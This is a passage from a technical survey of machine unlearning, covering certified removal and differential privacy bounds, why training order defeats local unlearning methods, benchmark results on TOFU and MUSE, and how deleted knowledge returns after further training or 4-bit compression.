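*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) illustrates perfect removal with a model that is just a single average. Suppose the model has learned the average of 4, 6 and 11, which is 7, and the owner of the 11 wants it removed. The developer multiplies 7 by 3, subtracts 11 and divides by 2. The result is 5, exactly the average of 4 and 6, so the model keeps no trace of the 11.

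Larger models are harder to compare because their training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires every possible set of weights to be as likely after unlearning as after retraining without the deleted data. Xu and colleagues point out that getting the same answers from both models on a finite list of prompts does not prove this.

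A looser version, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call certified removal, lets the probabilities differ slightly. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

and that the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. D is the full training data, F the forget set and R the retain set. A is the training procedure, so A(R) is the retrained model. U is the unlearning method, which starts from the trained model A(D). P is the probability over all the random choices in training and unlearning. Epsilon (ε) limits how much likelier any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. The ratio can be at most 1.105 when ε is 0.1, and at most 2.72 when ε is 1. Delta (δ) is roughly the probability that this limit fails.

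Suppose a snooper obtains the weights and thinks there is a 50% chance that the company trained on Alice's message and then unlearned it, and a 50% chance that it never used the message. If δ is zero, studying the weights can raise the snooper's confidence in either possibility to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1. The maximum is 73% when ε is 1 and over 99% when ε is 5, so the guarantee gives little protection when ε is 5.

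Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. An unlearning method might shrink that weight to 0.001, but anyone who sees that it isn't zero knows the record was there. Certified methods therefore usually add random noise to hide what remains.

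The guarantee also covers only the records in F, and Xu and colleagues note that removal requests for language models often can't identify a set of training records, because a fact may come from sources nobody has traced. If a company lists Alice's message but overlooks a summary that it also trained on, the retrained model could learn her door code from the summary, so the code could still be in the weights despite a valid certificate.

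### Differential privacy and the number of deletions

The formula comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that developers can build into training. It requires that changing any single record in the training data makes almost no difference to the probabilities of the resulting models, where ε and δ limit how large the difference can be. A model trained this way barely depends on Alice's message, so if she asks for its removal, the developer can leave the weights alone and still satisfy the definition of certified removal.

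Unlearning through differential privacy takes no extra work at deletion because the developer has already trained the model privately. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, stress that private training reduces accuracy from the start. Guo and colleagues measured this loss on photographs of house numbers. With ε at about 0.1, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy. When they trained only the network's feature extractor privately and used certified removal for the final layer, accuracy was 71.2%.

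The guarantee also weakens with each deletion. Huang and Canonne prove that after k separate requests ε can grow to kε, and δ to δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If each deletion has an ε of 0.1, 50 deletions can raise ε to 5 and multiply δ by about 1,400. Copies weaken the guarantee in the same way. If a developer trains on Alice's message and on three memories that the agent derived from it, a guarantee for single records protects her code with four times the stated ε.

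The limit can also be expressed as a deletion capacity, the number of records a method can remove before the model's performance on new data drops by more than a set amount. For a model with d weights and n training records, Sekhari and colleagues show that methods based on differential privacy can remove about n/√d records. A method that looks at the records to be deleted and stores a few statistics about the training data can remove about n/d^(1/4). With a million records and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, the capacities are 10,000 and 100,000 deletions. Huang and Canonne show that no method that stores only the model can do fundamentally better than n/√d in the worst case. These results hold for convex losses, meaning that the model's error, as a function of its weights, forms a single bowl.

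### Which models have guarantees

The bowl shape makes removal practical for linear and logistic regression, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. Training takes the weights to the bottom of the bowl. Removing a record moves the bottom slightly, and the developer can estimate its new position from the slope and curvature at the old one. In Guo and colleagues' method, the developer also adds a random term during the original training to hide the small error in this estimate. These errors add up over successive removals, and the developer has to retrain when their total exceeds a limit set in advance.

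For some tasks this works well. Guo and colleagues took an image network already trained on public data, left it unchanged, and trained only a linear layer on top with a million images of scenes. Preparing for deletion lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could then support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, and each removal took less than a 250th of the computation of retraining. In a separate test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped digits were harder to remove than typical ones because they had affected the weights more.

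Guo and colleagues also trained a linear layer on top of a public language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and data could be removed from that layer. Their method doesn't cover models that write text, because those models have many interacting layers and their training error has many local minima.

Later methods can, in principle, certify unlearning in any neural network. They usually rely on noisy fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on the retain set, limits the size of each update and adds random noise to every weight at every step. After enough steps, the result depends so little on the starting weights that it hardly matters whether the forget set influenced them. But the noise can also destroy what the model should keep. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports that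 noisy fine-tuning reduced a small image classifier's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. The total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights receives ten times as much noise.

They also argue that a certificate of this type can't both take little compute and preserve the model's accuracy. The certificate holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If a few steps of noisy fine-tuning reliably turned the trained model into an accurate unlearned one, the same steps would have to turn random weights into a nearly as accurate model. That would be a faster way to train from scratch, so the developer might as well retrain.

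Dolgova and Stich avoid this problem by certifying only starting points close to the retrained model, and they reduce the damage by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. This prevented the collapse in their tests on small image datasets. However, their certificate depends on the distance between the original and retrained models, which they estimate without proof. They say that certified methods still scale poorly to very large models. The survey *SoK* (2026) also describes certification of large deep models as an unsolved problem. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the record being removed, but its proof for noisy training is complete only for ridge regression, a type of linear model.

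A personal adapter is an exception. If a company trained a separate adapter on Alice's data and never used that data for the underlying model, discarding the whole adapter meets the retrain standard exactly, but she also loses everything else the adapter had learned about her.

### Why the order of training matters

Most practical unlearning methods for language models have no certificate. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines local methods, which compute their updates from the forget set alone and so avoid processing the retain set again. The simplest is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. The paper proves that a local method can't in general meet the retrain standard when the developer trained the model in stages and the method doesn't account for the order of the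 stages.

A model with one weight can show the problem. Suppose its prediction equals its weight, which starts at 0. Dataset A contains one example whose correct answer is 1, and dataset B contains one whose correct answer is 0. Each training stage balances fitting the new example against staying near the previous weight, which here moves the weight halfway to the new answer. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then back to 0.25, while training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then moves it to 0.5. A model trained only on B would stay at 0, so both models should have a weight of 0 after unlearning A.

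With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent on A moves the weight 10% further away from A's answer of 1:

| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 20 | −4.05 | −2.36 | 1.68 |

The model that learned A first reaches the target after three steps. The other takes about seven steps, and by then the first has gone well past the target. Someone who knew the learning order could stop each model at the target, but no single number of steps works for both. The gap between the models grows by 10% per step and exceeds 29 after 50 steps.

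Yu and colleagues prove the general result for linear models with more weights than training examples. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and Δₜ the difference after t steps. At each step, the correct answers in the forget set push both models equally, so this part of the update cancels when one subtracts one model from the other. That leaves

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

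where X holds the inputs of the k forget examples, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Changing the weights in some directions has no effect on predictions for the forget set. M is zero in those directions, and the difference between the models stays as it was. Along the remaining directions, the forget directions, every step multiplies the difference by a factor above one. In the one-weight example M is 0.1 and the factor is 1.1.

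The rest of the proof shows that training in opposite orders almost always leaves some difference along the forget directions, and that this difference affects predictions on a large enough test set. The gap between the two models' predictions therefore eventually grows exponentially. Once the gap is large enough, the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

In the one-weight example, both models have the same target because only B remains after the deletion. Targets can differ when two agents learned their *retained* data in different orders. Each agent would then have its own retrained twin, and some divergence between the agents would be correct.

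### The same effect in language models

Developers usually stop gradient ascent early because too much of it ruins a model, so a result about eventual growth in linear models might not matter in practice. Yu and colleagues tested whether it does on five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They trained adapters for each model in four stages, on following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The forget set was the refusals, which came first, second, third or last depending on the version. The other stages stayed in the same order, so all four versions of a model had the same retrained target.

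They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO. The side effects depended heavily on the order of training. After gradient ascent, the 13-billion-weight Llama model's mathematics accuracy rose by 12 percentage points in one ordering and 36 in another. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the change ranged from a loss of 22.5 points to a gain of 6. In the two smaller Llama models, versions gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged once it began, so testing a model beforehand would not have revealed the difference.

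Yu and colleagues also found a recency effect, in which models were usually slowest to unlearn what they had learned last. The next table gives their forget scores for gradient ascent, which measure how far the average log probability of refusals fell. A higher score means more forgetting.

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
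| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The negative score means that refusals became more likely. Across all three methods, the version that learned the refusals last had the lowest score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions used SimNPO. With Qwen 1.5B, the version that learned the refusals last scored 1.89, and the version that learned them first scored 0.74. With Qwen 14B, the version that learned them last scored 0.99, compared with 0.24 for first and 0.64 for second. Yu and colleagues mention only the Qwen 1.5B exception, but their figures show both.

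The evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern. Because of the cost, only the Qwen 1.5B runs were repeated with different random seeds. In tests with other learning rates, the recency effect held at every rate for Qwen 1.5B, but only at the higher rates for a Llama model. The experiments also didn't include retrained reference models, so they show how far the versions drifted from one another but not which came closest to the target.

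The order of training also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer suppressed another. In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, they trained two wordings of the same unsafe answer and one refusal in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned that wording first, the other wording also became less likely than the refusal. For Alice, this could mean that a model stops producing the sentence she deleted but still reveals her code in a different sentence.

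An agent that trains on each week's conversations is a staged model with a different history for every user. A removal method that worked on one user's agent may therefore fail on another's, even if both learned the same facts. The most recently learned data was also usually the hardest to unlearn, and users may well notice a mistake soon after making it. For example, Alice might paste her code into a chat on Monday and ask for its removal on Tuesday, after the agent has trained on it overnight. The order of deletion requests can matter too, according to *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026), which starts from a fixed trained model and studies different orders for a batch of pending deletions.

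### What the impossibility result leaves open

Yu and colleagues summarise their result as an "impossibility triangle". For a model trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set, it works without knowing the training history, and it meets the retrain standard. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training (such as training in separate shards), or certified methods with more access to the model or data.

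The company that runs an agent may be able to use these alternatives, since it trained the model and could have kept a record of the order of the training stages, along with earlier adapters and the remaining data. But using the remaining data doesn't guarantee success, and Yu and colleagues expect that more of it will be needed as the data becomes more varied.

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) gives the first theory of certified unlearning for models that learn one task after another. After each task, and for any sequence of deletion requests, the published model must satisfy the (ε, δ) condition relative to a model trained in order on the remaining tasks. The proofs allow the loss to have many local minima, but assume that its curvature is bounded, that the weights stay within a limited region around their starting point, and that training penalises large moves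 away from the previous weights.

Hu and colleagues' low-storage method relies on the fact that later training gradually weakens the effect of earlier training. It adds enough noise to mask the remaining difference from a model retrained without the deleted data. It works worst for recent tasks, because little training has followed them. A more accurate method stores information about the curvature of the loss and uses it to estimate the weights that retraining would produce. Both methods face a conflict between retention and deletion that does not arise for a model trained only once, because the better an agent retains what it learned earlier, the more there is to remove when someone asks.

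The certificate covers only the published model. The developer continues training from an internal copy without the noise, and in the method that needs less computation, the deleted task still influences that copy. The certificate would therefore not protect Alice from someone who steals the server.

Like an agent that never saw the deleted data, a model perfectly retrained without it may still infer a deleted fact from other records. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies models that predict numerical properties of materials, and calls a retrained model's error on the deleted record the "deletion floor". This error can be small if the remaining training data includes similar materials, so an accurate prediction after deletion doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

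## Experiments on removing data from model weights

Certified methods do not yet scale to large language models, so developers remove data from them using methods without a guarantee and then test the result. Most of these methods are short rounds of fine-tuning that push the model away from the forget set. They can stop a model from giving the deleted answers, but they usually damage some of its other abilities. In many experiments, the deleted answers have also come back after routine compression of the weights or training on harmless text.

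### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. The table gives the loss, the quantity each training step is meant to reduce, for gradient ascent and four later methods. Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and avg_F and avg_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

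| Method | Loss | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | avg_F[log π] | Make the deleted answers less likely |
| Gradient difference | avg_F[log π] − λ avg_R[log π] | Also keep training on retained answers |
| KL-constrained ascent | avg_F[log π] + λ avg_R[KL(π‖π₀)] | Also hold the original probabilities in place on retained prompts |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2/β) avg_F[log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)] | Push less hard as a deleted answer becomes unlikely |
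| Representation misdirection (RMU) | avg_F[‖h − v‖²] + α avg_R[‖h − h₀‖²] | Disrupt the model's internal activity on the forget set only |

The constants λ and α control how much weight the retain set gets, and β controls how soon NPO's updates weaken. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the last row, h is the activations, the numbers that a layer of the model computes from a prompt. h₀ is the original model's activations, and v is a random vector that the developer picks once.

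A toy model shows why plain ascent damages other answers. The model answers two questions about Alice, one about her door code and one about her bus number, and gives each correct answer a probability of 90%. Each answer's score is the sum of two weights, one specific to that question and one shared by both, and a logistic curve turns the score into a probability. Alice wants the code removed and the bus number kept. With λ, β and the step size all set to 1, the probabilities change as follows.

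| Method | Door code, 10 steps | Bus number, 10 steps | Door code, 20 steps | Bus number, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 10% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| KL-constrained ascent | 1% | 59% | 0% | 55% |
| NPO | 9% | 48% | 2% | 29% |
| NPO with a retain term | 27% | 88% | 4% | 92% |

After nine steps of plain ascent, the probability of the door code is already down to 1%. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling, and each further step still lowers the shared weight by almost 1. This also makes the bus number less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. In their tests, real language models ended up producing gibberish.

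Gradient difference raises the bus number's probability again. In the toy example, the probability settles at 50%, where the two pushes on the number's score balance, and a larger λ would keep it higher. The KL constraint has a similar effect, but only once the probabilities have started to move. NPO multiplies each step of plain ascent by 2π^β/(π^β + π₀^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the deleted answer becomes unlikely. On its own, NPO follows the same path as plain ascent in the toy example, but more slowly towards the end. Adding a retain term works much better, because that term can repair the shared weight once NPO's steps have become small.

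RMU acts on the model's internal activations, so it has no row in the toy table. It stops pushing the activations once they reach v, which prevents the endless drift of plain ascent. Xu and colleagues note in their survey that RMU's second term protects only the kinds of text that the retain set covers. The balance between the terms matters for NPO too. When its developers raised the weight on the retain set, forgetting and general ability both improved at first, but past some point forgetting got worse.

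### How TOFU and MUSE work

To judge whether a removal succeeded, researchers need to know exactly what the model learned from the forget set. The usual test is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which used the language model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then use an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these people don't exist, the model cannot have read about them anywhere else, and fine-tuning a reference model without them takes little compute. In a first draft, GPT-4 had most of the authors born in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes" and "tides" in their book titles, so the team specified details such as birthplace and genre in advance.

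TOFU scores a model's remaining ability on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. For each group, it measures the probability of the correct answer, how far the model's own answer overlaps with it, and a "truth ratio". The truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one. This detects a model that avoids the sentence it was trained on but still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so one very low score reduces it sharply. "Forget quality" is a statistical test of whether the truth ratios on the deleted authors look like those of the reference model.

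MUSE uses real news articles and books. According to *BLADE* (2026), the news part has 889 documents to forget and 1,777 to keep, and the books part has 4 to forget and 12 to keep. MUSE separately scores how closely the model can continue a deleted passage (verbatim memory) and how well it answers questions about the content (knowledge). It also checks whether someone could tell from the model's probabilities that the deleted text had been in the training data.

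In 2024, Maini and colleagues tested four existing methods on TOFU, a benchmark built on fictional authors, and found that none unlearned effectively. Later that year, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when removing half or more of these fictional authors, while older methods struggled to remove a tenth.

### What one removal costs now

Some recent results on TOFU are good. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, used NPO on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With the software's rounding corrected, the model assigned the deleted answers a probability of 2.9% and scored 93.8% on the retained ones. Qwen3.8, a newer model with 27 billion weights, lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Gradient difference cut its score on the deleted authors from 59.9% to 8.4%, but also cut its score on the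 retained authors from 59.7% to 40.7%.

Unlearning real news is harder. In Yuan and Yuan's MUSE experiments, the original model scored 54.4 on retained knowledge and a retrained model scored 55.4. All their unlearned versions scored between 35 and 42, so they lost roughly a quarter to a third of what they should have kept.

Developers can limit the damage by accepting less forgetting. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) considers only versions of a model that keep at least 95% of their original ability. Under that rule, its method cut accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, to an average of 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival method. Both scores are above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests the models kept some of the hazardous knowledge.

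General exams can also miss harm caused by removing data. The survey by Xu and colleagues cites work in which a narrow removal made a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and other work in which side effects appeared outside the usual list of tasks the model is meant to retain.

### Recovery by further training

An agent that learns from its work keeps training after a deletion, so the deletion has to survive later training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless training could undo a deletion. The researchers took a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned about all the TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them, until it no longer produced their full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the deleted authors, such as where they were born, and included their names.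 The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same phrasing as the deleted questions.

Training on the second set restored far more of the deleted names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set never restored any, while training on the second restored names after a few updates. With SCRUB, another unlearning method, training on the second set restored the names completely.

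Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the answers. Nearly all begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author born in...", followed by the name. Unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase much more than the names, so once the model relearned the phrase from examples about other authors, it produced the names again too.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had attributed the return of deleted knowledge to training on text about the same topic. Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR's on-topic sets were larger, so models trained on them had received more updates. When models received the same number of updates on every set, most of the difference disappeared. In one test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much knowledge as text about the deleted subject.

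Training an assistant on its users' chats may repeat the conditions of this experiment, because people phrase the same kind of message similarly. For example, a company might make its model unlearn Alice's door code and then train it on a hundred other messages of the form "my new door code is...". Nobody has run that test with door codes, and a random number may be harder to restore than a name.

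Behaviour right after unlearning only partly predicts how easily a model will recover the deleted knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible that knowledge remains inside the model before any further training. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover it (a correlation of −0.70). The score still predicted recovery, though more weakly (a correlation of 0.33), among models that were equally capable and appeared to have forgotten equally well.

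### Recovery after compression

Companies often compress a finished model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. This rounds every weight to one of a few values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that the steps between values are about 16 times wider with 4 bits than with 8. If unlearning moved a weight by less than a step, the old and new weights may round to the same value, and the change disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning typically changes a weight in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by around a millionth, several hundred times less than a step. After compression, the model's score on hazardous biology rose by 0.06 to 0.07 for every gradient-based unlearning method the paper tested.

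Small changes should not all vanish, however. Some weights lie so close to a boundary between two steps that even a tiny change moves them across it, and over billions of weights these cases should preserve much of the overall effect. Yuan and Yuan found a reason why this often fails. Five of the seven public unlearning code repositories they examined store weights during training in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 when they run on a single processor. In this format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so if each training step adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1 every time. In the two most widely used repositories, 83 to 95% of the weights never changed.

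The format's values are closer together near zero, so almost all the unlearning took place in very small weights, and some kinds of 4-bit compression round those to the same few values as before unlearning. To fix this, Yuan and Yuan round up or down at random, with the closer value proportionally more likely. A step of 0.003 then moves a weight from 1 to 1.0078 about 38% of the time, so the average change is 0.003. They compared random rounding with ordinary rounding on MUSE's news articles, using NPO with a retain term and three runs of each version.

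| Model | Verbatim memory before compression | After 4-bit compression | Retained knowledge before compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.0 | 46.8 | 54.4 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.0 | 20.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary rounding, full run | 0.0 | 30.2 | 40.9 |
| Random rounding, full run | 0.0 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary rounding, stopped early | 9.1 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Random rounding, stopped early | 10.8 | 12.8 | 36.0 |

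Compression with ordinary rounding restored well over half of the verbatim memory that the compressed original model had. The effect was larger for gradient difference on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, where compression raised the score on deleted TOFU answers from 2.2% to 62.7%. However, a common 4-bit method that adjusts its steps for small groups of weights restored little of the verbatim text.

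### Reworded questions

A model can stop reproducing a text verbatim and still answer questions about its content. The fully unlearned model with ordinary rounding scored 0 on verbatim memory but 49.4 on questions about the deleted articles. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports scores on these questions of about 66 for the original MUSE model and 33 for a retrained one. By that measure, unlearning removed only about half of the knowledge that came from the articles.

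Yu and colleagues found that whether unlearning one wording suppresses another can also depend on the order of training. Yoon and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having a language model reword the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The effect was then no longer mostly limited to the stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, training on similar questions about other authors brought back none of the deleted names.

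The reworded set also did less damage, because the model needed fewer steps to forget, but the damage was still large. On the retained authors, overlap with the correct answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the original wording, and the average probability of a correct answer was only 6%, compared with 0.4%.

### Whether newer methods resist recovery

Developers of newer methods can reply that better techniques avoid these failures, and the compression results support them. Random rounding cut the return of verbatim text from 30.2 to 0.1 after a full run, although that figure overstates the success. The fully unlearned models scored far below the retrained model, which still scores 20 because anyone who can write news can guess some of an article's next words. They also gave the deleted articles such low probabilities that someone checking those probabilities could pick the articles out.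 The versions that stopped early are a fairer test, and the difference there was still large, with a rise of 2.1 points with random rounding and 24.9 with ordinary rounding.

The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* also withstood compression fairly well. Its verbatim score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and its knowledge score from 19.4 to 28.8, but both stayed below the retrained model's. *KUDA* (2026), which disrupts internal representations as RMU does, found no consistent recovery after compression, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) force the unlearned model's outputs on deleted examples to differ from the original's by at least half a rounding step. They report that forgetting then survives compression to 4 bits.

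*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares how much forgotten information models recover after further training. Because a model that has forgotten less has less to recover, the paper compares models that had forgotten almost exactly the same amount. The version with the paper's additional technique still recovered less on both datasets.

Newer methods resist recovery better, but only certain kinds of recovery, and they can reduce the knowledge a model is meant to keep. Random rounding lowered retained knowledge by about 3 to 4 points in the MUSE runs. Combined with gradient difference on a small Qwen model, it failed badly at the standard settings, leaving a score of 26% on retained answers and 6% after compression. Yuan and Yuan say that developers have to retune the learning rate or stop training earlier.

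A developer could protect a deletion by making the weights hard to change, but the agent would then struggle to learn anything new. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) argues that researchers should test together whether the deletion lasts and whether the model can still learn, since a model that keeps its existing skills may still be unable to learn a new task without recovering what it forgot.

### Many requests in a row

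Most of these experiments remove everything at once. But a company running an agent would get requests every week, and each removal would start from a model already changed by earlier ones. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) applied five requests in a row to a Llama model with 3 billion weights, with each request covering two TOFU authors. The last column of the table shows the share of words in the deleted answers that the model still predicted correctly. Unlike NPO, SimNPO doesn't compare the model with the original. O³ and ALKN are methods for repeated requests.

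| Method | Utility after first request | Utility after fifth | Deleted words still predicted after fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.224 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.66 |
| O³ | 0.664 | 0.639 | 0.91 |
| ALKN | 0.436 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| NPO with projection | 0.614 | 0.571 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO with projection | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.71 |

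NPO barely reduced the model's utility after the first request, but by the fifth the model had lost nearly a third of it. With O³, the model stayed close to the original in both ability and retained information. O³ leaves the base model unchanged and switches on an adapter when a detector flags a question as concerning deleted material, so the model still gives the old answer to any such question the detector misses.

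The last two rows add the technique that Belieni and colleagues propose, which stops later removals from disturbing earlier ones. After each request, it records the main directions of the deleted examples' activations as they enter each layer of the model, and stores these directions as the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces every later update G with

G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. For an input x that lies along the stored directions, VVᵀx equals x, so the update multiplied by x is zero and the layer responds to x as it did before. Each request adds up to 256 directions per layer, which leaves less room for later changes. The protection is only approximate in practice, and Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not test for recovery by further training.

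*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 300 deletion requests. Its method, FIT, skips parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm depending on how strongly the model reacts to the text, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most. The scores measure how closely the model matches one trained without the deleted data, so 1 is a perfect match and forgetting too much can lower the score. The next table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and its last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

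| Method | Forgetting, 60 requests | Forgetting, 300 | Retention, 60 requests | Retention, 300 | Mathematics, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 50.8% |
| NPO with a KL term | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 53.0% |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 57.1% |
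| FIT | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 57.0% |

Gradient ascent had made the model unusable by the sixtieth request. FIT held up best, but it also drifted away from the reference model, and general skills weren't always preserved as well as they were in this test. On Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, FIT's forgetting score was the same after 300 requests as after 60, but accuracy in mathematics was 74.3%, compared with 84.8% for the reference model.

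ALKN performed fairly well over 300 requests in this experiment but collapsed within five requests in the other. The models, data and tuning all differed, so neither result settles how good ALKN is. A company choosing a method would have to test it on its own model with a realistic series of requests.

Methods that protect general ability can also become worse at forgetting. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with SimNPO lost 37% of its retained knowledge after four successive deletion requests on MUSE's news articles. Adding a term that separates deleted from retained material inside the model cut this loss to 3%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.84 after the first request to 0.60 after the fourth. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did better. Through five rounds of 80 TOFU questions each, it stayed close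 to a retrained model on the deleted answers and kept reasonable performance on the rest.

### From invented authors to real people

In these experiments, researchers know exactly what the model should forget, so they can compare it with a model that never saw the material, repeat the removal with different methods, and measure what else changed. Maini and colleagues designed the TOFU benchmark to resemble the case of a private person who appears in a single article, which they consider more realistic than erasing a celebrity.

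The case of Alice's door code would be close to this if a company fine-tuned a model on her chats and could list every message and memory that contained the code. An incomplete list undermines this kind of test, as it does a certificate. TOFU's forget set contains all the model's training data about an author, whereas the data about a real person may include a flatmate's messages and web pages that nobody has connected with that person.

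Belieni and colleagues came closer to this case with RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people whom models learn about in their original training. Over five requests covering 20 people, SimNPO with projection reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.72 in the original model to 0.15, and the model's utility barely changed. But they tested forgetting with the same questions they had used for unlearning. They also had no model trained without those 20 people for comparison, since building one would mean finding every page that mentions them and repeating the original training.

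The experiments also did not include any model larger than the 27-billion-weight Qwen model, and Yuan and Yuan changed only 4 of its 64 layers.

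## Proofs and systems for removing data from an agent's stored state

Developers rarely have the resources to work out what a large model's weights would have been without the deleted data. This is easier to work out for an agent's transcript, summaries, plans and key-value cache, because the agent produced them one step at a time and its software can run those steps again. Most researchers have nevertheless worked on weights. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 112 of the 435 entries are about undoing what a system has taken in, and almost all of those change model parameters.

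Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 include proofs. One restores the agent to its state before it received the information, then reruns it without that information. The other encrypts every memory and destroys keys so that nobody can read the deleted message or anything the agent wrote from it.

### Running the agent again without the message

Yao and colleagues describe an agent as a sequence of states:

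R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

Here o_t is the input at step t, such as a user's message, a tool's result or a retrieved memory. R_t is everything the running agent holds at that step, including its summaries, plans and cache, and F is the model together with the software around it. Suppose Alice's door code enters at step τ (tau) of a T-step session. Her agent's never-saw-it twin receives the same inputs, but without the code at step τ.

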